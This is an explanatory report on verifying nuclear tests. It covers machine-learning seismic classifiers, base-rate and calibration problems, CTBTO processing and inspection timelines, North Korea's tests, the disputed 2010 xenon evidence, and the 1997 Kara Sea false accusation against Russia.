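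The Livermore figure is lower than the 97.56 per cent for quarry blasts, but it is more useful to a treaty monitor because it comes from real nuclear tests at locations that were not in the model's training data. Barama and Kong found that the models performed well at new test locations.

### Unfamiliar places and events

Other classifiers have performed less well when conditions changed. Kharita and colleagues took a network that had scored 94 per cent and tested it on blasts from the same region, changing only the distance. These blasts were recorded within 50 kilometres, closer than most of those in its training data. The network labelled 99 of them as explosions and 82 as surface events.

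They then added more training data, including 2,502 recordings of nearby blasts. A different network trained on this larger set labelled 130 of the events as explosions and 33 as surface events. Part of the gain may come from the change of network, but the result suggests more varied examples help.

Linville (2023), in *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling*, notes that models trained in one region typically do not work well in another. The usual remedy is to retrain them on labelled events from the new region. This works for quarry blasts in a place like Utah, where there are plenty of examples, but not for a country's first nuclear test, because there are no earlier tests from that country to train on.

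Programs that only detect signals have the same weakness. *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection* found that detection networks failed to generalize to source regions absent from their training data. Sidik (2026) reports that a model for finding weak signals also does poorly outside its training area, mainly with S waves. Poor S-wave detection would be a particular problem for any later step that compares P and S waves.

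An event may also be of a kind for which the classifier has no label. *A generalized deep learning model to detect and classify volcano seismicity* (2025) describes a network that was 87 per cent accurate on its test set but mislabelled distant earthquakes, which were not in its training data. Linville proposes combining several models and having them abstain when a signal is too unfamiliar for a good decision, which would be more useful to a monitor than a confident guess.

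Weed, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Seismic Events*, reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on 30,000 events from the United States Geological Survey. The most important inputs were depth, magnitude, latitude and longitude. A model with those inputs can do well partly by learning where the quarries are, which doesn't help it identify an explosion somewhere new.

### Too few explosions to learn from

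Good modern recordings of nuclear explosions are scarce because countries that signed the test ban treaty have stopped testing (Barama, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network*). The Livermore researchers therefore use old recordings made on paper or film. Most other studies use industrial blasts. In the Pacific Northwest data, about 99 per cent of the "explosions" are probable quarry blasts.

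Researchers are trying several substitutes. Barama and colleagues also ran their network on deliberate chemical explosions to see if they could stand in for nuclear ones. *Learning Event Classification in North-East China Using Augmented Data* (2025) describes a classifier for events below magnitude 4 near the North Korean test site. Its developers added computer-generated seismograms because they had too few real explosions, and report promising preliminary results.

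In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tests too small for seismometers to be much use. For 66 million scenarios, they simulated the gamma rays that an inspector would measure outside the test vessel. Their classifier was more than 95 per cent accurate at telling whether a test's yield exceeded 1 kilogram of TNT, even when the true yield was only 100 grams above or below that threshold. Its accuracy at a real site would depend on how closely the simulation matches a real test, which simulating more scenarios cannot establish.

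### What 99 per cent means when tests are rare

Suppose one in 10,000 events is a nuclear test. A million events would then include 100 tests and 999,900 other events. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the tests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other events would flag 99 tests and 9,999 other events. Only 99 of its 10,098 positive verdicts, or about 1 per cent, would be right.

The general formula is

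chance that a positive verdict is right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the base rate, d is the share of tests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other events that it wrongly flags. The base rate makes an enormous difference. If one in ten shallow events beside a known test site were a test, a positive verdict from the same classifier would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

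A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still miss every explosion. In the data that Weed and colleagues used, a program that labelled every event an earthquake would have been 90.6 per cent accurate. For the events that CTBTO analysts have reviewed, labelling every event "not a test" would be correct more than 99.999 per cent of the time.

A second check of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Applied to the 10,098 flagged events, it would keep 98 of the 99 real nuclear tests and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About 50 per cent of the events flagged by both checks would then be real, and a third independent check would raise that to 99 per cent.

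The improvement depends on the second test rejecting nearly all of the first one's false alarms. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, it will reject fewer:

| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Chance that a double positive is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 1% |

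Even a modest overlap between the two tests' errors removes most of the benefit of adding the second test. The second test could still be 99 per cent accurate on events in general, so its published accuracy would not reveal the overlap. Someone would have to run it on the events that the first test got wrong to find out.

Different classifiers will probably make some of the same errors. Two networks trained on the same catalogue will learn from the same mislabelled events. A network and a traditional P-to-S ratio may also share errors, because the network built by Srivastava and colleagues responds most strongly to the arrival of the P and S waves. Both could misclassify a shallow earthquake with unusually weak S waves. Adding more stations reduces the effect of local noise, but an unusual source may produce misleading signals at all of them.

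One test per 10,000 events is also a generous assumption. The IDC's reviewed bulletin contains about one declared test in 127,000 events. At that rate, a verdict of "nuclear test" that passed two independent checks, each 99 per cent accurate, would be right only about 7 per cent of the time.

### Whether the stated probabilities are right

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events occur. For example, about 90 per cent of the events it rates as 90 per cent likely to be explosions should turn out to be explosions. A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated, for instance if it is right nine times out of ten but assigns its verdict a probability of 99.9 per cent every time. An overseer deciding how strongly to act on a verdict needs both the label and the probability to be right.

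Even a well-calibrated classifier can mislead if the mix of events changes. Barama and Kong trained on equal numbers of nuclear and earthquake recordings. Leaving noise aside, the probabilities from such a model describe a world in which every second event is a nuclear test. To adjust them for the real world, multiply the odds:

real odds = stated odds × (real odds of a test before the verdict / odds in the training data)

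Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of tests and other events gives an event a 99 per cent probability of being a test, or odds of 99 to 1. If one in 10,000 real events is a test, the true odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 per cent. The classifier's figure would have to be 99.99 per cent for the event to have an even chance of being a test.

A claim that precise is very hard to check. Among 10,000 recordings given a probability of 99.99 per cent, one should be misclassified, and nobody has enough held-out nuclear recordings to count errors that rare. The 1,000 held-out earthquakes in the Livermore study are also too few. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on them, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

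Researchers can fix part of this by testing classifiers on far more earthquakes, which are plentiful in most regions of interest. But they cannot measure what share of nuclear tests a classifier catches at a new site until someone conducts a nuclear test there. The false alarm rate at such a site may therefore be well known while the miss rate is a guess based on other sites.

Some training methods discourage overconfidence. Srivastava and colleagues blended pairs of recordings and trained the network to give a correspondingly mixed answer. They also set its target for a correct label slightly below full certainty. Both steps may help with ambiguous events, but someone still has to compare the network's probabilities with known outcomes to find out whether they are right.

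Kharita and colleagues found that their networks' confidence stayed above 90 per cent for clear signals out to about 20 kilometres, and fell sharply for weak signals and beyond about 60 kilometres. This is encouraging, although confidence can fall when it should and still be too high.

### What the IDC leaves to machines

The IDC's NET-VISA program assembles signals into events but does not identify what caused those events. It uses past data on how each station behaves to pick the most probable set of events. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes a recent change to the program. It used to retrain itself every week on about three months of data, and experts worried that a training error could disrupt daily operations. The new version is trained on about ten years of data. In a trial of roughly eight weeks, the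 program's overlap with the analysts' list of events rose from 77 to 78 per cent.

The same researchers also score the program on a combined error measure that counts a missed event about ten times as much as a false one. This weighting is reasonable for a first draft, because an analyst can delete a false event but may never notice a missing one, though it would be a poor choice if the program's verdicts went straight to governments.

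The centre has moved slowly. NET-VISA has run alongside the older program since January 2018, and Le Bras, who presented the work for the CTBTO, said it would take over only if it earned enough confidence. During that time analysts used it to look for events the older program had missed. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023) found in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that this added about 4.6 per cent to the events on the analysts' list. Member states gave their approval in 2025, more than seven years after the parallel run began.

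Analysts still correct the automatic lists by searching the recordings for events that the software missed and rejecting some that it listed. The missed events make up about 17 to 21 per cent of the events in the bulletin, according to Ali and Alamneh's *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*. Most are below magnitude 4, the range in which a small or muffled test would fall. Villarroel (2025) reports in *Infrasound analysis in the International Data Centre Operations* that since 2010 analysts have reviewed more than 117,700 automatic events built from very low-frequency sound in the air and kept 62,700, or just over half.

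The centre screens events by cause only after this review, using fixed criteria. It is also developing software to estimate moment tensors, which Hoggard's method needs as input. CTBTO plans to use the software when states request expert analysis of individual events, as the treaty allows.

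## How long does confirmation of a suspected nuclear test take?

Governments usually receive a seismic report of a suspected nuclear test within two hours, and a version corrected by analysts within two or three days. Evidence that the explosion was nuclear takes longer, if it comes at all. For two of North Korea's six tests, the CTBTO found radioactive gas that it treats as confirmation. The gas was detected about two weeks after the 2006 test and 55 days after the 2013 test. Inspectors could in principle reach a site within six days of a request, but no state has the right to request an inspection yet.

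### From the first list to the reviewed bulletin

The IDC completes its first automatic list of events within an hour of the primary seismic and underwater stations recording the signals, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. The automatic location of the Kara Sea event in 1997 took about as long. The list gives an event's time, location and size but not its cause, and the location can be imprecise. In *North Korea*, Pearce, the head of the IDC's analysis section, reports that the first list placed North Korea's 2006 test somewhere within an area of almost 2,500 square kilometres.

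For the second list, due at four hours, computers request recordings from auxiliary seismic stations, but only for events already on the first list. The auxiliary stations therefore provide no data at this point on an event missing from that list. The computers also add very low-frequency sound, which arrives later because it travels slowly through the air. The third list, at six hours, adds signals that arrived late.

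Analysts are the first people to examine the results, and their review roughly halves the number of events. They delete false events, separate events that the computers merged, and rejoin events that the computers split in two. The treaty's two-day limit for the reviewed bulletin starts at the end of the day of the event, so the bulletin on an event just after midnight could take almost three days and still be on time.

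The corrections can be large. After North Korea's test of September 2017, analysts revised their magnitude estimate from 5.8 to 6.1, which means twice the ground motion. They also narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres (CTBTO, *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*, 2017).

Automatic screening follows the reviewed bulletin. In 2006 the screening took two hours and left ten of the day's 100 or more events on the list, including the North Korean test. The screened list now excludes a much smaller share of events, and Villagran-Herrera expects it to include 65 to 70 per cent of those reviewed.

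By this stage a government should know where the event happened and how large it was, and may know that it was an explosion. In 2009 it was not entirely clear that the event was an explosion, because the signals looked mostly like an explosion's but had some features of an earthquake's, according to CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009). Seismic data cannot show that an explosion was nuclear.

### Waiting for the gas

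An underground nuclear explosion produces several radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and so can seep through cracks that trap other products of the explosion. At the station, one common type of detector collects air for 12 hours, extracts the xenon for about 7 and counts its radiation for about 11 (De Geer, 2012, *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*). Someone then has to review the result.

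Weather models can predict when xenon from a test should reach a monitoring station, if any escaped. In 2006 the nearest working xenon station in the network was at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres from the North Korean test site. The CTBTO calculated that the gas would get there on 22 October, 13 days after the test, and the station recorded raised levels at about that time. By the 2009 test the network had 22 xenon stations instead of ten, some of them close to North Korea. The gas was forecast to arrive between 1 and 3 June, but the stations detected none.

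Delay also weakens the evidence. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every 5.2 days, so after 55 days only about one part in 1,400 of the original amount is left. Xenon-131m has a half-life of 11.8 days, so about one part in 25 is left after the same period. Because the two decay at different rates, analysts can use their ratio to estimate when the gas formed. In 2013 the ratio indicated that nuclear fission had occurred more than 50 days earlier, which was consistent with the date of the test.

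However, fission in reactors also produces xenon, and plants that make medical isotopes release it too. When the CTBTO announced the 2013 detection, 70 days after the test, its xenon specialist said the team was still ruling out other sources. The CTBTO says it has since placed three mobile detectors in Japan to measure the normal background.

The 2013 case also shows the risk of ending a search too early. Japan's atomic energy agency examined data from stations in and around Japan for three weeks after the test and found no significant sign of it, according to its paper *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. The xenon arrived five weeks after that search ended.

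### Satellite images

The treaty sets no timetable for satellite images, because satellites are not part of the International Monitoring System. States may use their own satellites and cite what they find when they ask for an inspection. The treaty commits its members to consider adding satellite monitoring.

Satellite images can be available within days. Five days after the September 2017 test, KGOU (2017), an American public radio station, reported that satellite images showed rock slides near the test site. Such images can support a location estimated from seismic data and reveal tunnelling or unusual activity before a test. But an earthquake can also cause a rock slide, and a small, deep explosion may leave no mark on the surface.

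### Inspection on the ground

Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), any member state may request an inspection on another member's territory or in a place that no state controls, such as the open ocean. The request must be based on data from the international network, technical information that a state has gathered lawfully by its own means, or both. Members should first try to clear up the matter by asking for an explanation, but they do not have to.

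After that the treaty sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Director-General acknowledges the request | 2 hours |
| The Director-General passes it to the suspected state | 6 hours |
| The suspected state explains the event | 72 hours after the Director-General asks |
| The Executive Council decides | 96 hours after the request |
| Inspectors arrive at the point of entry | 6 days after the request |
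| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| The inspection ends | 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension |

At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote for the inspection, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. Once inspectors have sent their progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling, the most intrusive step, needs a separate majority vote.

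The suspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty and restrict access to some places, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive inspection request may have to pay for the preparations and may temporarily lose the right to request more.

The inspectors report facts, and the Council considers whether anyone broke the treaty. The treaty gives the Council four days to decide on sending inspectors but sets no deadline for this final judgment.

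Inspectors are more likely to find evidence if they arrive early, because it fades. De Geer cites estimates that xenon-133 at the surface above a test could reach several thousand becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per cubic metre after two weeks, but at most several thousandths of a becquerel after four months. Good equipment could still detect the smaller amount, even though it is about a million times lower. Inspectors at the site may therefore detect xenon from a well-sealed test even when distant stations don't. In 2009 an inspection would have had a good chance of finding the xenon that never reached the network.

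No state can use this procedure before the treaty enters into force. Only states bound by the treaty can request an inspection or have a duty to accept one, and no state is bound yet. The Executive Council that would have to vote does not exist yet either. The preparatory commission now working in Vienna can run the sensors because the countries that host them have agreed, but an inspection needs access to the territory of the suspected state.

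North Korea is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, so the treaty could apply there only after North Korea had agreed to admit inspectors. In September 2026 it rejected an international call to stop nuclear tests, according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026). Inspectors have practised in large field exercises, including one in 2008 at the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, but the deadlines have never been applied in a real dispute.

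### North Korea's six tests

The CTBTO published an account of each test, from CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* to the one for September 2017. Together with press reports, they give this record:

| Test | First automatic report | Reviewed bulletin | North Korea's announcement | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Under 2 hours | 2 days later | Same day, after notice on 3 October | Xenon in Canada after about 2 weeks |
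| 25 May 2009 | 90 minutes | Under 48 hours | Same day, after the first report | None |
| 12 February 2013 | Just over 1 hour | Next day | Same morning, after the first report | Xenon in Japan after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | About 1 hour | Next day | Same day | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | Soon after the event | Within days | Same day | No detection reported |
| 3 September 2017 | About 1 hour | 2 days later | Same day | None found by the CTBTO; South Korea reported xenon |

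The seismic reports were consistently quick, and more stations contributed over time. Twenty-two stations recorded the 2006 test, and more than 100 contributed to the analysis in September 2016 and again in 2017. The gas results did not improve in the same way. The network made its first xenon detection with only ten xenon stations and has made no conclusive one since 2013.

On 11 March 2016, 65 days after the January explosion, the evidence was still inconclusive, according to CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016). Several stations had measured radioactivity that might have come from the test or from something else, and the chance of a useful detection was falling.

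Authorities disagreed about whether they had detected radioactivity from North Korea's 2017 test. That September, Associated Press' *The Latest* (2017) reported that South Korea's nuclear safety commission had found xenon-133 and linked it to the test. The commission could not tell what kind of bomb North Korea had used, because it had not found the other isotopes that normally accompany xenon-133. Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues write in *Analysis of IMS radionuclide station and laboratory measurements* (2018) that the CTBTO sent three air-filter samples from the Russian station at Ussuriysk to laboratories, and later had laboratories analyse slightly raised xenon levels from mid-October. In April 2018 the CTBTO said it had detected no radioactivity from the test. South Korea was using its own samples, so both may be right about what their detectors recorded. But xenon-133 alone is weak evidence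 of a test in a region with reactors.

This record suggests that a government should conclude little when no gas appears. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that an explosion was nuclear, or odds of 9 to 1. The CTBTO got no clear gas detection after four of six real nuclear tests, and one would expect none after a chemical explosion. The missing gas therefore lowers the odds to about 6 to 1 (9 × 4/6), and the government should still be about 86 per cent sure. Six tests at one site are a small sample, but the effect would be modest even if the true detection rate were one in two.

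### Why governments did not wait for the gas

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006, about a week before xenon from that year's nuclear test was due in Canada. It imposed more on 12 June 2009, after the predicted arrival dates had passed without a detection, and on 7 March 2013, a month before xenon from the 2013 test reached Japan. In 2017 it imposed sanctions eight days after the test.

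Some governments had evidence of their own. Physics Today's *The missing radionuclides from North Korea’s nuclear test* (2009) reports that an American aircraft picked up radioactive traces within days of the 2006 test. In 2009 no one published gas evidence, and governments relied on other grounds. De Geer writes that there was general agreement that the test was nuclear because of its size, about 4.6 kilotons, and because the country's first test, at the same site, had been nuclear.

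North Korea's announcements provided much of the remaining confirmation. They settled who was responsible and ruled out the most likely innocent explanations, an earthquake or a mining blast. In 2009 and 2013 they also came after the automatic seismic reports, so the computers had located the event independently of the announcements. A seismic signal and a later announcement that match in time and place support each other well.

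On 25 May 2009, the head of the CTBTO condemned North Korea's announced nuclear test as a serious violation of the norm against testing, before the organization's own analysts had confirmed it. CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009), which gives the technical findings from the same day, states that further analysis was still needed to confirm that the signal was man-made.

But a government that wants to look powerful has a reason to exaggerate. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* raises the possibility that the 2009 event was a non-nuclear explosion staged to look like a nuclear test. This was unlikely, because it would have taken thousands of tons of conventional explosives, but North Korea's announcement was not enough to rule it out. In January 2016 North Korea said that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's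 *North Korea Claims Hydrogen Bomb Test*, the explosion was about the size of North Korea's 2013 test, and a South Korean military official pointed out that other countries' hydrogen bomb tests had been far larger. Governments had good reason to believe that a test had taken place, but much less reason to believe that the device was a hydrogen bomb.

For the alleged 2020 test at Lop Nur, governments have no such announcement to go on.

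### Radioactive traces without a tremor: the 2010 claim

A suspicious tremor is usually the first evidence of an underground nuclear test. In May 2010, however, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea, although nobody had reported such a tremor. Almost two years later, Lars-Erik De Geer of the Swedish Defence Research Agency argued that the source was a small underground nuclear test on about 11 May.

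De Geer's argument rested partly on the South Korean sample, which contained about four times as much xenon-135 as xenon-133, measured by radioactivity. That ratio halves roughly every ten hours, so a few days earlier it would have been about a hundred times higher. He calculated a ratio of only 0.3 to 0.5 for an ordinary power reactor.

The stronger evidence was barium-140, found on Okinawa. Barium is not a gas, and the stations found no iodine or other products that normally escape from a damaged reactor. De Geer concluded that the barium had left the ground as xenon-140, a gas that decays into barium-140. Xenon-140 has a half-life of 13.6 seconds, so about 95 per cent of it decays within a minute. A sudden explosion could push it out before it decayed, but a slow leak could not.

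Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, and the ratio of the two shows how much time has passed. De Geer estimated that the suspected test took place at 06:00 UTC on 11 May, with an error of 18 hours in one direction and 30 in the other. Leaving out one calibration correction, for how the detector counts simultaneous gamma rays, would have moved the start of that range by more than three days.

The xenon measurements did not fit this date well. De Geer first explained them with two tests about a month apart in the same chamber. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, called that scenario extraordinarily artificial in *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), published by 38 North, a website about North Korea. He also noted that several radiochemists had reviewed De Geer's paper and agreed with it, though one thought a single explosion explained the data better.

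The seismologists Schaff, Kim and Richards then searched seismic recordings from the five days in 2010 that De Geer's scenarios involved (*Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, 2012). They found no signal and concluded that no explosion above about a ton in close contact with the rock had taken place near the test site on those days. De Geer had relied on an earlier estimate that an explosion of up to about 50 tons could go undetected from outside the country. If a cavity muffled the blast by a factor of 20 to 40, the one-ton limit would rise to 20 to 40 tons, so the search made a test much less likely but did not rule it out.

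In 2015 two other seismologists, Zhang and Wen, reported a very small event near the site on 12 May 2010, which seemed to supply the missing evidence. But De Geer had supported his case with a North Korean newspaper report of successful fusion reactions, and 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) points out that the first media report of that success appeared more than seven hours before the tremor. The same article found satellite images from before and after the date inconclusive. De Geer defended his claim on 38 North a few weeks later. In 2017 seismologists including Kim, Schaff and Richards compared the tremor's P and S waves with those of other events in the region and judged it to be an earthquake.

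The seismic evidence for a test is now weak, but an earthquake does not explain the barium. An inspection in the summer of 2010 might have settled the matter, since xenon can remain detectable above an underground test for up to four months. By the time De Geer's article appeared in early 2012, any xenon would have decayed.

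## What happened when the United States acted on a first verdict in 1997?

In August 1997, four days after a small tremor in the Arctic, the US government accused Russia of a probable nuclear test. It took eleven weeks to drop the accusation. The tremor was almost certainly an earthquake under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the Russian test site on the island of Novaya Zemlya. Computers had placed it at sea within about an hour. Analysts then set aside some of the data, wrongly linked the tremor to suspicious activity at the test site, and sent policymakers the wrong coordinates.

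### Activity at the test site

Russia had not tested since 1990 and had signed the test ban treaty in 1996, but American intelligence agencies were still closely watching the test site at Novaya Zemlya. Satellite photographs from the summer of 1997 showed test equipment going down into holes, with cables running to nearby buildings. An intelligence analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for past nuclear tests, according to the front-page Washington Post report *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997). On 14 August the Air Force sent a plane with radiation detectors downwind of the site, and it found nothing.

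Russia said the activity was for weapons experiments without a nuclear chain reaction, which the treaty allows. The United States carried out two such experiments in Nevada that year. Sykes (1997) writes in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* that these experiments probably use similar equipment to real tests, so photographs of the preparations could not show which kind Russia was planning.

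### From the tremor to the protest

The tremor came at 02:11 GMT on Saturday 16 August, with a magnitude of about 3.5. Signals went automatically to the prototype International Data Centre, then in Arlington, Virginia, where computers put the source about 100 kilometres from the test site. The Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal and his colleagues later estimated the location more carefully. Coordinates in Ringdal (1997), *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, show that the automatic location was only about 30 kilometres from their estimate.

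The computers made the first estimate from three stations, without the nearest one in the treaty network. That station, an array of seismometers in northern Norway called ARCESS, was out of action from 8 June to 29 August because of a power surge, according to NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary*. Ringdal praises the automatic result, but he also writes that the centre's initial analysis did not rule out a location on land and found signals similar to an explosion's. Smith gives an account more favourable to the centre, in which it placed the event at sea from the outset. The coordinates themselves were indeed at sea.

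On Monday 18 August, the Air Force unit that monitors nuclear tests passed the data to the CIA, which called an emergency meeting of about ten specialists from several agencies. The specialists threw out the signals from Russia and Sweden because they thought the sensors there were not properly calibrated. Sykes says the first American estimate of the location used only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia (*False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate*, 2000).

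An event is hard to locate from two stations that lie in the same direction from it. The time between the arrival of the P and S waves gives the event's distance from a station, but many places lie at that distance. FINES in Finland, one of the stations American analysts relied on, is almost equally far from the test site and the earthquake. As van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998) explain in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*, the time between the waves there was therefore nearly the same as for the Soviet nuclear test of October 1990. A station in another direction would have distinguished the two places.

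Even so, the specialists concluded that the event was probably at sea and only possibly at the test site. The alert sent to policymakers that day instead placed it definitely at the test site and gave the coordinates of a past Russian nuclear test. Intelligence officials told Smith they could not explain the mistake. The data centre's analysts finished their own review at about the same time and confirmed the location at sea, so comparing their coordinates with the alert's would have exposed the error.

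On 20 August the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the White House, met about the alert. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain strongly, and an American diplomat delivered another strong complaint in Moscow. Given the specialists' actual opinion, it was reasonable to ask Russia for an explanation but not to assert that it had probably tested a weapon.

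### Why the coincidence was so persuasive

The activity at the test site made analysts more inclined to interpret the seismic data as evidence of an explosion. A senior Pentagon official told Smith that it had left the intelligence community "spring-loaded" to reach that conclusion.

The coincidence may have been less unlikely than it looked. Sykes counts five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya between 1986 and 1997, or about one every two years. At that rate, the chance of one in any given three days is about 1 in 270. But the site had been unusually busy for months. If an earthquake at any time in a 60-day period would have seemed equally suspicious, the chance rises to about 1 in 13. In a similar coincidence, seismometers recorded four earthquakes at the American test site in Nevada on the day of the second US experiment.

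Smith also reports that the tremor's timing, close to 5 a.m. at the site, matched the punctuality of past Russian tests. This was weak evidence of a test, because the tremor came at 02:11 GMT, which is eleven minutes past the hour in Russia.

Analysts also risked counting the same evidence twice. If they read an unclear signal as a test because the site was busy, they could not then use the signal to confirm that the activity was a test. The signal's location did not depend on the photographs, and it was evidence against a test.

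Past experience should also have made officials more cautious. Defense Department officials had called several earlier small events suspicious or hard to identify, but Sykes reports that special studies found each to be an earthquake.

### The evidence for an earthquake

In October, Columbia University seismologists Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim set out the case in a *Nature* paper, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997). They relied first on the location, where the water is about 400 metres deep. The CIA had looked there for signs of drilling or an underwater blast and found none.

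Their other evidence came largely from KEV, a station in northern Finland near the broken ARCESS array. KEV was not part of the treaty network, but it had recorded earlier Soviet nuclear tests. The gap between the P and S waves there was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test. By a rule of thumb, each second adds about 8 kilometres, which would put the source some 64 kilometres farther from KEV than the test site is. Van der Vink and colleagues calculate that the source was at least 80 kilometres from the site. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event as viewed from GSN* (1997), a Los Alamos study, gives the same minimum and uses a second station to place the source under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site.

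KEV also recorded P waves that were weak relative to the S waves, as expected from an earthquake. Ringdal searched records from Spitsbergen by eye and found a smaller tremor, of magnitude 2.6, from the same place about four hours later. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but Richards and Kim say that any aftershock of a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. Some officials answered that Russia might have set off two small devices under the seabed, according to Sykes, but they had no evidence of the drilling this would have required.

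### Two readings of the outcome

In the autumn George Tenet, the director of the CIA, asked four outside experts to review the case. They were Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the agency; the physicist Sidney Drell; Roger Hagengruber of Sandia National Laboratories; and Eugene Herrin, who chaired the military's main panel of seismic advisers. On 4 November the agency summarized their findings in its *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997). They concluded that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear and not connected with the activity on Novaya Zemlya, but that experts could not tell for certain from the seismic data whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

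The statement also defended the agencies on the grounds that they had met the short deadlines policymakers expected and had changed their conclusion after more detailed analysis in the following weeks. This is a fair defence of a quick and uncertain answer, but it does not excuse the alert, which contained coordinates that no seismic analysis had produced and omitted the doubts of the specialists who wrote it. Analysts could also have met the deadline without ignoring the location that the data centre's computers had supplied within about an hour.

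Richards and Kim thought the evidence plainly showed an earthquake, and Sykes wrote of a "strong consensus" among experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada. Herrin had told Smith much the same in October, before the CIA published its summary. The panel's report was classified, so outsiders could not tell how much of the remaining uncertainty came from its members.

Sykes overstated the agreement, however, because Ringdal was sure of the location but not the cause. In *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region* (1998), Ringdal and his Norwegian and Russian co-authors directly disputed the claim that seismology had proved the event was an earthquake. At their own array, two groups of sensors less than 30 kilometres apart had recorded P-to-S ratios that differed by a factor of four for the same nuclear explosion. Larger explosions also tended to have higher ratios. The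 KEV comparison was between a small tremor and a nuclear test about a hundred times larger, so the difference in ratio might partly reflect size. This objection was weaker at the high frequencies used at KEV, where Ringdal could not test whether size had the same effect.

Later work on the tremor's depth largely settled the matter. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, re-examined the available records, using 36 arrival times from 23 stations. They concluded that the source was at least 10 kilometres down and probably 20 to 30, far too deep for a bomb. The records also lacked the repeating signal that an underwater explosion makes as its gas bubble expands and contracts. The depth estimate depended on readings from Amderma, the nearest station, whose tapes had reached Ringdal's Russian colleagues some weeks after the tremor.

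The CIA was therefore too cautious about calling the tremor an earthquake, but its caution had some respectable scientific support in 1997. The tremor's location had already shown that it was not a Russian nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya, whether or not it was an earthquake.

### Why the withdrawal took eleven weeks

On 21 August, the day after the protest, Ringdal faxed the Pentagon office responsible for nuclear treaties to say that the event was at sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site. On 27 August the US government released a statement, prepared in case of a leak, that described an event with "explosive characteristics" near the Russian test range. Cerniello reports in *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site* that a Pentagon spokesman repeated this on 28 August but added that officials had reached no conclusion. The Washington Times reported the same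 day that the first data had produced "high confidence" in a nuclear test.

Public statements continued to lag behind the evidence:

| What experts had found | What officials said afterwards |
|---|---|
| 21 August: Norwegian seismologists put the tremor at sea | 2 September: experts disagree about whether it was on land or at sea |
| Early September: an Air Force study and a new report from the CIA's committee both put it at sea | Late September: the event is "unresolved" |
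| 11 September: British government scientists find it similar to an earthquake of 1986 | 17 October: it was more likely than not an explosion |
| Late October: the outside panel finds that it was almost certainly not nuclear | 4 November: the CIA publicly accepts this |

Robert Bell, who was responsible for defence programmes at the National Security Council, made the statement of 17 October. The CIA's committee had concluded more than a month earlier that the tremor was not connected to the test site, but Smith found that this conclusion had apparently not reached the council. The alert had prompted a White House meeting within two days, but there seems to have been no comparable way to get the correction to the people who had acted on the alert.

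Senior officials also had something to lose by retracting the allegation. Sykes argues that once it had gone up the chain of command, it was hard for anyone near the top to call it false. Richards and Kim write that by October, critics would ask officials why they had taken so long if they accepted that the event was an earthquake, and would ask for evidence if they did not. Every week of delay made the first question more embarrassing, which gave officials another reason to keep calling the case open.

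The CIA also demanded more evidence to withdraw the claim than it had needed to make it. It had sent the original alert on partial data, but an intelligence official told Smith that it wanted "positive evidence" before calling the tremor an earthquake. The official also said that the agency had few records of earlier earthquakes in the area for comparison.

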